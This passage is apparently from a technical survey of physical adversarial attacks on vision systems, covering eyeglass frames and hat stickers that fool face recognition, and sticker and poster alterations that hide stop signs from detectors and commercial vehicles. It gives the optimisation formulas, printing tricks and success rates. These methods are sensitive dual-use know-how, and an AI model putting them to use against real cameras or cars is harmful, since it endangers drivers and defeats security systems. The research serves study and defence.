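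Attacks usually lose some strength when they move from simulators to real objects. The car pattern in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* succeeded 66% to 73% of the time on a scale model, depending on the type of network. The paper attributes the drop from simulation mainly to virtual scenes that did not match the real ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which attacks models that control robots, attributes the drop to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion in the physical scenes. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that simple digital imitations of a printed patch did not reproduce its effects in the real scene.

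The loss is sometimes slight, as *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports for textured cubes and cylinders optimised under randomised lighting to mislead a robot. The objects also worked when they moved or were partly covered. A robot's workspace is probably easier to simulate than a street, because its size, camera and lighting vary less.

Some attackers now adjust the distribution to the scene. *AdvDyn* (2026), which presents an attack on infrared cameras, argues that fixed ranges are too limited for scenes with stray heat and long viewing distances. It strengthens the simulated noise in complicated scenes and blurs distant targets to imitate the effect of the air between target and camera.

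A simulation that gets the success rate wrong can still help in choosing between patterns. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons to paint on a face and used an image generator to predict their effect on face recognition. They then tested three patterns on 20 people, in 1,120 photographs. The simulation overestimated how well the patterns worked, but it generally ranked the patterns and the recognition models in the right order.

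## Eyeglass frames and a hat sticker: attacks on face recognition

In the 2016 print test, the attacker could change every pixel of a picture, but only slightly. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) instead recoloured only the pixels covered by a pair of eyeglass frames, and let those pixels change as much as a printer allowed. Their work did not build on the print test. Kurakin and colleagues note that the eyeglass study was made public after their own but had been submitted to a conference earlier.

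Researchers on face recognition call an untargeted attack dodging and a targeted one impersonation.

### Confining the change to the frames

Sharif and colleagues started from a 39-layer network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. For the tests with real frames, they retrained its last layers to make two classifiers, one for 10 people and one for 143. Both included the three researchers who would wear the frames. A network that wasn't trained on the wearers' faces would always misidentify them, so dodging it would not show that the frames worked.

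Digital attacks that altered the whole face always succeeded, changing each pixel by an average of only 1.7 brightness levels. But printing and scanning a perturbation altered its pixels by an average of 22.9 levels, so the attackers could not have reproduced such a faint pattern on skin.

They therefore used a mask, which marks the pixels that the frames cover in the photograph. These pixels made up about 6.5% of the image, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. Gradient descent started from a solid colour and changed only the pixels inside the mask. It used the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy.

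Frames slip on the nose, so at every step the attackers shifted the pattern at random by up to three pixels and rotated it by up to four degrees. They also summed the loss over a set of photographs of the wearer in slightly different poses, to find one pattern that worked on all of them. This is a narrow form of expectation over transformation, in which real photographs supply most of the variation.

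### Total variation and the non-printability score

A camera blurs sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. To avoid patterns that depend on them, Sharif and colleagues penalised the total variation (TV) of the pattern r:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

The sum runs over all pixels, and each term compares a pixel with its neighbours below and to the right. A single row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while a smooth row of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6. The smooth pattern also looks more like an ordinary pair of glasses.

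The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. The attackers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours they found to a set P of 30. The score of a pixel with colour q is the product of its distances from all of them:

NPS(q) = ∏ |q − p|, over every colour p in P

If P held only two colours, at distances 0.1 and 0.6 from q, the score for q would be 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A pixel that exactly matches any printable colour scores zero. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

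The score multiplies the distances to all 30 palette colours, so it is 1 if every distance is 1 but about one billionth if every distance is 0.5. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on extreme colours, which are far from most of the palette.

To impersonate a target t, the attacker minimises the sum of all three parts, where X is the set of photographs and w₁ and w₂ are weights:

Σ loss(x + r, t) over all x in X + w₁ · TV(r) + w₂ · NPS(r)

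For dodging, the attacker instead raises the loss for the wearer's own class. The formula is structured like the 2013 L-BFGS objective, but it replaces the penalty on the size of the change with two penalties on patterns that would be lost in printing or photographing.

Even a printable colour comes out slightly wrong, so the attackers measured which colour the printer produced for each colour requested, then requested the one that printed closest to the colour they wanted.

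### Three wearers in a windowless room

Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression and moved slightly between shots. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per session. Without adversarial frames, both networks recognised all three wearers in every photograph. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The last column counts only photographs in which the target's probability exceeded a threshold that a careful operator might set (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger).

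| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 10 people | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| First author | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second author | 10 people | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| Second author | 143 people | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Third author | 10 people | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| Third author | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was much more reliable than impersonation, which mostly worked for four of the six pairs of wearer and target and mostly failed for the other two. The effective sample size for impersonation is six, because the photographs within a session all show the same face in the same frames.

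Reaching the 80% in the first row also required larger frames, covering 10% of the image. With the standard frames, the first author never dodged the smaller network. He was the only wearer with glasses on in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

### The 2016 frames tested again

The same team repeated the attack three years later, in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), on four networks and with more head movement. The old method succeeded at dodging in 67% of video frames and at impersonation in 31%. Two of the three wearers averaged about 95% at dodging, and the third, again the first author, averaged 9%.

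A new method trains an image generator to draw eyeglass frames that resemble real designs and fool the face recogniser. Its success rates were 97% for dodging and about 68% for impersonation. The impersonation comparison is somewhat unfair to the old method, because when the new method failed on a target, the team picked another at random, then tested the old method on the final target.

A digital experiment in the same paper shows why the frames need large changes. The team ran PGD on only the frame pixels, with a limit of 0.12 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 31 brightness levels. That is nearly twice the largest limit in the 2016 print test, yet impersonation succeeded only 3% to 13% of the time. Raising the limit to 0.47, or about 120 levels, increased the success rate to between 78% and 100%.

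Printed frames with the least printable colours had about a third of the odds of success of those with the most printable. On the two networks with the larger architecture, turning the head 10 degrees up, down or sideways roughly halved the odds. Changes in lighting made no significant difference, but the team had simulated them during the optimisation. When they left out this simulation for one wearer, the success rate for dodging fell from 88% to 40%.

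In 2016, the attackers described their frames as inconspicuous without surveying anyone. In 2019, they showed 301 people pictures of frames, none worn on a face, and asked which were real designs. Participants marked 61% of the real frames as real, compared with 45% of those the new method had made for printing and 34% of those from the old method.

### AdvHat: lowering a similarity

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) used a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat to attack ArcFace, then among the best public face recognition systems. They wanted to keep the system from recognizing the wearer, which is called dodging.

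ArcFace does not assign a face to one of a fixed list of people. It turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and its training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. A system built on it compares a new embedding with a stored one and accepts the match if they are similar enough. The people it has to recognise were usually not in the training data, so there is no class score for an attacker to lower. Komkov and Petiushko lowered the similarity itself:

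loss = cos(e, e₀) + λ · TV(sticker)

Here e is the embedding of the face with the sticker, and e₀ is the embedding of an ordinary photograph of the same person. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. For embeddings of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6. The second term is the same total variation as for the eyeglasses. Komkov and Petiushko left out the non-printability score because it had made no difference in their experiments. A score that is almost zero for moderate colours may be too weak to steer the search, so their result does not contradict the finding that unprintable colours hurt the eyeglass attack.

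A flat sticker bends and tilts when it is placed on a hat. Komkov and Petiushko modelled the bend as a parabola, z = a · x², where x is the distance from the sticker's centre line and z is how far the sticker recedes. Paper does not stretch, so each point keeps its distance from the centre line, measured along the curve. With a at 0.5, a point 1 unit from the centre line before bending ends up 0.89 units to the side and 0.40 units back. A rotation in three dimensions then adds the tilt. The published formula swaps the sideways distances before and after bending and, taken literally, would make the sticker wider as it bends.

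The program bends the sticker, places it on a large photograph of the face, and then shrinks the picture to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace takes, all with differentiable operations. Shrinking the picture last blends the edge of the sticker with the skin and hat around it, as in a real photograph.

Like MIM, the search steps along the sign of an accumulated gradient. It averages each new gradient over a batch of pictures in which the sticker's curve, tilt and position vary slightly. Unlike MIM on a digital image, the attack does not limit pixel changes to a small epsilon.

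The optimization runs in two stages, and the second uses a step one fifth as long and stronger momentum. The program tracks the loss on one picture with the most realistic placement and fits a straight line to the latest 100 values. Each stage ends when this line stops falling.

### Similarity with and without the sticker

Komkov and Petiushko made a sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36, using three photographs per person. They compared a photograph of each person in a plain hat with one in the hat and printed sticker. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity to the person's reference photograph by more than 0.5. The two smaller drops were both for children under 10, whose similarity was already lower without the sticker.

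With the sticker on, only one of the ten people had a similarity above 0.2. In a standard test, ArcFace's acceptance threshold ranged from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator tolerates. Nine of the ten would therefore have failed even the lowest threshold. Almost all of them also resembled at least one of 1,000 strangers in a public database more closely than they resembled themselves.

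These figures lack a control for the effect of the paper sticker itself. The attackers had photographed everyone with a blank white sticker to measure its position, but did not report how it affected the similarity.

Four of the ten then wore their stickers again for photographs in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. Similarity was higher than in the first test, but the attack still worked. Similarity stayed below 0.2 when the wearer leaned forward, and rose gradually as the head tilted back and less of the sticker showed. Komkov and Petiushko warn that this test was very small. The stickers also lowered similarity, though by less, on other networks from the same public collection, which had different designs and training data.

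### The same system attacked from the forehead, nose and glasses

Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, offer a partial check on these results, though not a fully independent one, because they attacked the same ArcFace network and Petiushko worked on both studies. They photographed a printed chessboard on the face and fitted the pattern to each of its squares, instead of modelling the curve with a formula. They used only shades of grey, because printing and photographing had changed the colours too much. They updated the patch with the same rule as MIM.

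The goal was impersonation, which AdvHat had not attempted. Before the attack, the wearers' similarity to themselves was 0.65 to 0.70 and their similarity to the target was below 0.30. These are the averages afterwards:

| Patch | Similarity to | Digital test | Printed and worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Wearer | 0.317 | 0.305 |
| Eyeglasses | Target | 0.451 | 0.363 |
| Forehead | Wearer | 0.273 | 0.323 |
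| Forehead | Target | 0.421 | 0.391 |

Both printed patches roughly halved the wearer's similarity to themselves, which supports AdvHat's main result. The evidence for impersonation is weak. Similarity to the target exceeded similarity to the wearer by only 0.06 or 0.07, each similarity had a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, and the tests with worn patches used five photographs for the glasses and three for the forehead. The similarity to the target, 0.36 to 0.39, would also pass only at a lenient threshold. A third patch, on the nose, worked digitally if it was large enough but failed once printed.

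Both studies found that patches work better closer to the eyes. When Komkov and Petiushko used the gradient to set the sticker's height, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes, and the finished patterns looked like raised eyebrows. Pautov and colleagues saw sketches of facial features appear in their patches.

### Transfer to unknown systems

All of these attackers knew the weights of the network they wanted to fool. Sharif and colleagues also impersonated people on a commercial service in 2016, averaging 25 to 134 queries per attempt, but they submitted digitally edited pictures instead of wearing the glasses. In their 2019 study, videos in which printed frames had fooled one architecture also fooled a second architecture 20% to 52% of the time.

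*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. A program tries adding soft grey blobs to a forehead patch, checks ArcFace's similarity score each time, and keeps the blob that lowers the score most. The same patch is used for every wearer. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, and ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older network that was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

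An attack that works better on the unseen network than on the known one is suspicious, and the digital controls suggest why. This is the share of faces in a standard dataset that each network failed to verify:

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

An unoptimised piece of someone else's forehead accounted for most of the attack's effect on FaceNet, so the high transfer rate is stronger evidence of FaceNet's weakness than of the optimised patch's strength. Optimisation clearly mattered for ArcFace, and the 2.3% for a plain rectangle suggests that the control missing from AdvHat would not have changed its result much. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test commercial systems.

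Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face recognition camera with patches shown on a phone screen held near the mouth. They optimised the patches on three public networks at once. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 56% of attempts with patches optimised using a total-variation penalty and 48% with patches optimised without it, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same kind of screen. A blank screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people.

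Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a screen makes the smoothness penalty unnecessary, and that dropping the penalty helps the patch transfer. But in their tests, the smoother version did better on the camera and on both online systems. With five volunteers, the difference on the camera may be due to chance.

The face paint of Borsukiewicz and colleagues had less effect. Across ten networks, their best pattern lowered average accuracy on real faces from 99.5% to 80.2%, and a random pattern lowered it to 94.9%. Their simulation had predicted 26.2% for the best pattern. Results varied widely between networks, with accuracy falling to about 50% on two versions of FaceNet but staying above 90% on all three transformers.

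### Thresholds, detectors and anti-spoofing

Raising the acceptance threshold makes impersonation harder, as the eyeglass results show, but it makes dodging easier because the attacker needs a smaller drop in similarity. Several of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. The researchers suggest that phones set a strict threshold to keep strangers out. The right threshold depends on which attack the operator is more worried about, since failing to recognize a phone's owner is a nuisance, but missing someone defeats the purpose of a surveillance system.

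Another option is a second network that detects attacks. In 2019, Sharif and colleagues trained one that detected every attack in its test set. They then added the detector's loss to their attack's objective and fooled both networks, with success rates about as high as before. The only drawback was that people found the resulting frames slightly less realistic. The test was digital, so it doesn't show whether printed frames could do the same.

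Many commercial systems also include anti-spoofing checks to tell a live face from a photograph or a mask. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test these proprietary defences, though they reported their findings to the camera's manufacturer. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that such checks can expose flat accessories, which also work less well on commercial systems. It adds that transferring attacks to unknown commercial systems without any queries remains a central challenge. Attackers have had more success with textured 3D meshes, which evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems in physical tests described in the survey.

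## Stop signs: from a sign classifier to commercial vehicles

An altered road sign has to fool a network for most of a car's approach, whereas the eyeglass wearers of 2016 stood at a fixed distance from the camera. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues tried to fool a small sign classifier this way by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Other researchers then asked whether such signs also fool object detectors, and later whether they fool the systems in cars on the market.

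### Stickers shaped like graffiti

The attack, called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for a perturbation δ that makes the classifier read the sign as a chosen class t:

minimise over δ: λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + the average over i of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t)

As in the eyeglass attack, a mask M confines the change to a chosen area, and NPS is the non-printability score. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, RP2 sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, but the first term keeps it small. The last term averages the loss for the target class over many images xᵢ of the sign.

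The images xᵢ include photographs of a real sign taken at various distances, angles and light levels, as well as synthetic variations in cropping, brightness and shape. The turtle's makers had used only synthetic views, which Eykholt and colleagues thought could miss subtle physical effects. The photographs are taken before the stickers exist, so the program has to draw the stickers into each one. The function Tᵢ warps them to fit, so if a photograph shows a rotated sign, Tᵢ rotates the stickers by the same amount.

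The position of the stickers affected how well they worked. To find the sign's weak areas, the attackers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign and penalised its L1 norm, which favours a pattern concentrated in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and computed the final pattern with an L2 penalty. They shaped the masks like graffiti or abstract art so people would mistake the stickers for ordinary vandalism.

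### Fifteen positions and a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

The laboratory tests used photographs of each sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose the target class and had read the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the drive-by tests, a phone mounted on a car travelling at up to 32 km/h recorded video, starting about 75 metres from the sign, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

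| Alteration | Classifier | Target | Laboratory positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

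The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within about three metres of the sign, and in four of those cases the classifier still output "stop". Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract-art stickers a probability of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop".

The drive-by results don't include frame totals. A share of 84.8% requires at least 33 sampled frames, but frames from one drive toward the sign look similar, so they count as fewer independent tests.

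The experimenters also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification. When they instead cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign visible, the abstract-art stickers produced the target class 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misread the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so cropping affected which wrong label they gave more than how often they were wrong.

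### The same signs in front of a detector

A car's camera images aren't already cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector to find it. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from the sticker study. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, on the grounds that the result was too clear to need a significance test.

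It attributes the difference mainly to the cropping. A sign that fills its crop looks much the same from near and far once software has resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifier hardly tested the stickers against the changes in distance they were supposed to withstand. A detector's boxes are less exact. Under a common scoring rule, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size passes even if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, so the pattern may be well off-centre in the box. YOLO also bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifier received, and uses the sign's surroundings.

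These objections are reasonable, but the test switched from a classifier to detectors and also to networks that had been trained on different pictures and not used to compute the stickers. The stickers may have failed only because they did not transfer, which is common even between classifiers. The random crops support this explanation, since imprecise framing alone did not stop most of the attacks. Finding out whether detectors are inherently harder to fool required a pattern computed on a detector.

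That December, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, showed stickers computed on YOLO. In their video, YOLO found the stop sign only when the camera was close to it. The note did not include the algorithm or the frame counts, so others could not yet check the demonstration.

### ShapeShifter: fooling every region proposal

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN and published their code. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first marks rectangles, called region proposals, where the picture may contain an object. The second classifies the content of each rectangle and adjusts its edges.

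A stop sign can lie inside several overlapping proposals of different sizes and shapes, and the attack has to mislead the classifier in all of them, because one proposal classified as a stop sign is enough for a detection. If the attack fooled the classifier on each of ten proposals 90% of the time, independently, it would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time. The attack's real odds are better because overlapping proposals share most of their pixels.

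A second problem is that the attacker cannot backpropagate through the selection of proposals. Between the stages, the detector discards rectangles that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one, and this keep-or-discard decision has no useful derivative. At every step of the attack, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving rectangles as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage only. This gradient does not account for how repainting the sign moves the rectangles, but the approximation was good enough in practice.

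They combined the tanh variable of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which keeps pixels in the valid range, with expectation over transformation:

minimise over w: the average over views of [ (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m ] + c · ‖tanh(w) − x‖²

Here x is the ordinary stop sign, and Lᵢ is the classification loss for the target class in the i-th of m proposals. Each view shows the sign on a random background, at a random position, rotation and size. The constant c multiplies the distance, so a smaller c allows a larger change.

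Averaging the losses directs the search towards the proposals where the attack still fails. Suppose the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in two proposals and 0.01 in a third. The cross-entropy losses are then 0.11, 0.11 and 4.61, so the third proposal accounts for about 95% of the total.

Even with the L2 penalty, a change large enough to work through a camera made the sign hard for people to recognise, because L2 distance does not reflect how much more visible changes are on light colours. Chen and colleagues therefore altered only the red area and left the white lettering unchanged.

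### From 15 positions to 1,217 frames

Chen and colleagues designed one stop sign to be detected as a person, one to be detected as a sports ball and one to cause any mistake, and made a strong and a weak version of each. They photographed the prints from the same distances and angles as in the sticker study and ignored detections below 30% confidence. The last column includes photographs in which the detector found nothing.

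| Printed sign | Read as the target | Not read as a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Person, strong | 87% | 93% |
| Sports ball, strong | 40% | 93% |
| Any mistake, strong | – | 73% |
| Person, weak | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball, weak | 27% | 53% |
| Any mistake, weak | – | 53% |

In eight of the 15 positions, the detector labelled the strong sports-ball sign a cake. All three strong signs failed at 60 degrees, an angle the simulated views did not cover.

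They then drove towards the strong signs in a car park at 8 to 24 km/h, recording from about 60 metres away, with an unaltered stop sign next to each print. Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered sign in every frame, so distance and motion blur cannot explain the results for the altered ones:

| Printed sign | Frames | Target class | Other object | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
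| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Any mistake | 367 | – | 6 | 361 | 0 |

The detector recognised an altered stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames. The frames come from just three recordings, but because each print had a control beside it, they are enough to show that a physical pattern can fool a detector from a moving car.

The signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested the indoor photographs on seven detectors trained on the same dataset. All seven still found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs of the any-mistake sign, which had never been detected as a stop sign in the drive-by test. The person sign transferred better. Two detectors found a stop sign in only one or two of its photographs, and a third found one in four. The other four detectors found one in 11 to 15.

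### The reply from the sticker group

Three months after ShapeShifter appeared, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) published the method behind their YOLO stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all, without a separate proposal stage. The attack minimises the highest stop-sign probability in any box, so each step targets the box where that probability is currently highest. ShapeShifter instead optimises an average over all the proposals at once.

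Patterns from the original RP2 failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the new version placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. It also replaced the norm of the perturbation with total variation, the smoothness penalty from the eyeglass attack, because the norm produced pixelated patterns that stopped working at a distance.

Eykholt and colleagues filmed the signs from nine metres away until they had left the picture. They used the same videos to test transfer to Faster R-CNN. The table shows the frames in which each detector found no stop sign:

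| Alteration | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Comparing the sticker attack with ShapeShifter is not straightforward, because two of the sticker group's choices make their attack look stronger. They gave no figures for an unaltered sign, and some frames show only part of the sign, which a detector might miss without any attack. Their Faster R-CNN also reported only objects with at least 80% confidence, whereas Chen and colleagues counted a stop sign at 30%.

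Both sides of the dispute were right about what they had tested. Stickers computed on a classifier did not fool detectors, but patterns computed on a detector fooled that detector. It remained uncertain how well patterns transfer to an unfamiliar model, which matters most for cars because their software is secret. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested a detector in isolation. Like Lu and colleagues, they assumed that a real system would act on the majority of frames, but later tests on commercial vehicles suggested that many don't.

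### Four commercial vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its model. Because the result comes from one system, it provides little evidence of how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 and 2024 vehicle models from different brands. One recognised stop signs, two speed-limit signs and one both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers chose three published attacks that hide a sign, including the 2018 sticker attack on YOLO, because these had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. They computed each attack on two public detectors. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and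 detector, and they drove past the sign three times for each.

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% (published rate 63.5%), 84.5% (60.5%) and 98.7% (98.8%) of the time. Poor rebuilding is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the vehicles.

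Only two of the 30 combinations worked at all, and both hid the stop sign from the same vehicle on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers. Each of the two successful attacks worked with only one of the two public detectors, and neither worked on that vehicle's speed-limit function. The third attack failed on all four vehicles, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle with it. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of their results.

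They estimate that the tests represent at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is generous, because they count all the sales of five brands, only four of which they tested, and assume that one model represents its whole brand.

### A sign the car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the results were partly explained by what the vehicles do after detecting a sign. They showed a sign to a stationary vehicle for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four vehicles still behaved as if the sign were there. A stop sign stayed on the display until the vehicle had passed the sign's position, and a speed limit appeared once the vehicle reached that position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

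With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to keep it hidden throughout the approach, because one brief detection puts it on the display. The same memory helps an attack that makes the detector report a nonexistent sign, since that attack needs to work only once.

Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the vehicle to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in them with probabilities f₁ to fₘ. Wang and colleagues calculate the chance of fooling the whole system as follows:

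hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the chance of success in each of five stretches is 50%, a hiding attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Earlier studies would have scored both at 50%, because they averaged over frames or distances.

The number of stretches, m, is d/(v · t), where d is the distance at which the system first detects an unaltered sign, v is the vehicle's speed and t is the time the system takes to memorise a sign. If d is 30 metres, v is 15 metres per second and t is one second, m is 2.

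Wang and colleagues applied the new measure to printed stop signs and public detectors, averaging over typical speeds and memorising times of up to one second. On the detectors they were designed for, the three hiding attacks had average success rates of 47.5% to 87.1% by the old measure and 5.2% to 45.1% by the new one. On six other detectors, the averages fell from 35.7–42.6% to 11.0–14.5%.

Including memory can also change which attack is stronger. One earlier study had proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack was stronger by the old measure. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the six other detectors, and the hiding attack 12.4%. Eykholt and colleagues had tried a similar appearing attack in 2018, using stickers on a wall and a cupboard that made YOLO report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames. Some of those videos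 would count as failed attacks under a majority vote, but a short run of such frames might be enough to fool a system that remembers signs.

### How much does the memory explain?

Memory cannot be the main reason for all 28 failures. The one vehicle that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the only vehicle that an attack fooled did remember them. Each combination succeeded on all three of its drives or on none. If the attacks had nearly worked but failed because of an occasional detection, some mixed results would be likely. The results fit a failure to transfer at least as well as they fit memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

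Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. But a print that fools a detector at 20 metres will often fool it at 18 metres too, so the formula probably underestimates how often a hiding attack works.

The vehicles moved at only 8 km/h, the speed limit on the car park roof where the tests took place. At that speed, a vehicle takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with just over two at 48 km/h. The slow approach gave the systems more chances to detect the sign, so the same attacks might work better at normal driving speeds.

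Under the new measure, a late detection also counts as a complete failure of the attack. On the detector it was designed for, the 2018 sticker attack hid the sign at least 99.9% of the time beyond 20 metres but only 10% to 42% of the time within 15 metres. A car at 15 metres per second covers those last 15 metres in one second. Eykholt and colleagues had already pointed out in their 2017 note that a detection a few feet from the sign probably comes too late for safe braking. So an attack that scores low on the new measure could still endanger a car that brakes automatically.

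The vehicle tests did not include signs altered to be mistaken for a different sign, which was the aim of the original stickers. The effect of such signs would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in the vehicle's memory, and Wang and colleagues leave that open.

### Why not just cover the sign?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that the sticker attack takes much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Wind also blows signs over, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less accurately might even make the car less safe.

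The objection is strong against hiding attacks but weaker against stickers that cause a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, because a car designed to handle missing signs may still act on a sign it detects. Stickers also have an advantage over covering the sign with a bag if nobody notices them, and recent work has concentrated on making them less noticeable.

*The Outline of Deception*, from late 2025, argues that most sign patches fail in this respect because they cover the numbers, words or arrows that drivers look at and have to stay in place for a long time to be useful. Its attack puts the pattern along the edge of the sign. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in a picture, finds the edge, and a generator network fills it with a pattern that matches the sign's colour and texture. The paper reports success rates of up to 90% and says that printed versions worked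 from various distances and angles. But like the 2017 sticker study, it treats sign recognition as classification, so the objection about detectors applies to it as well.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025) describe an attack that doesn't use signs in *PHANTOM*. They place a picture of a vehicle on the road surface, distorted so that it looks three-dimensional from the height and position of an approaching car's camera. The picture is meant to make the car detect a vehicle that isn't there and brake. They report success rates above 90% in good conditions and 60% to 80% in poor ones, on four detectors that they had not used to design the picture. They ran all of these tests in a driving simulator. A person looking from the same spot might also mistake the picture for a real vehicle, so this attack is less clear evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks than stickers on a stop sign are.

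## Patches, clothing and vehicle paint: attacks on object detectors

Adversarial stickers and eyeglass frames have to fit a particular object, such as a stop sign or a face. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that is not tied to one object and makes no attempt to keep the change small. It replaces part of the picture with a garish sticker that can lie anywhere in the scene, and leaves every other pixel unchanged.

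### A small region with free colours

A patch can give a few pixels any colour, unlike FGSM, BIM and MIM, which can change every pixel slightly. In the linear example used for FGSM, shifting all 150,528 inputs by 0.007 moved the score by 10.5. If the attacker can turn mid-grey pixels fully black or white, each input moves by 0.5, and changing about 2,100 inputs, or 1.4% of the image, has the same effect.

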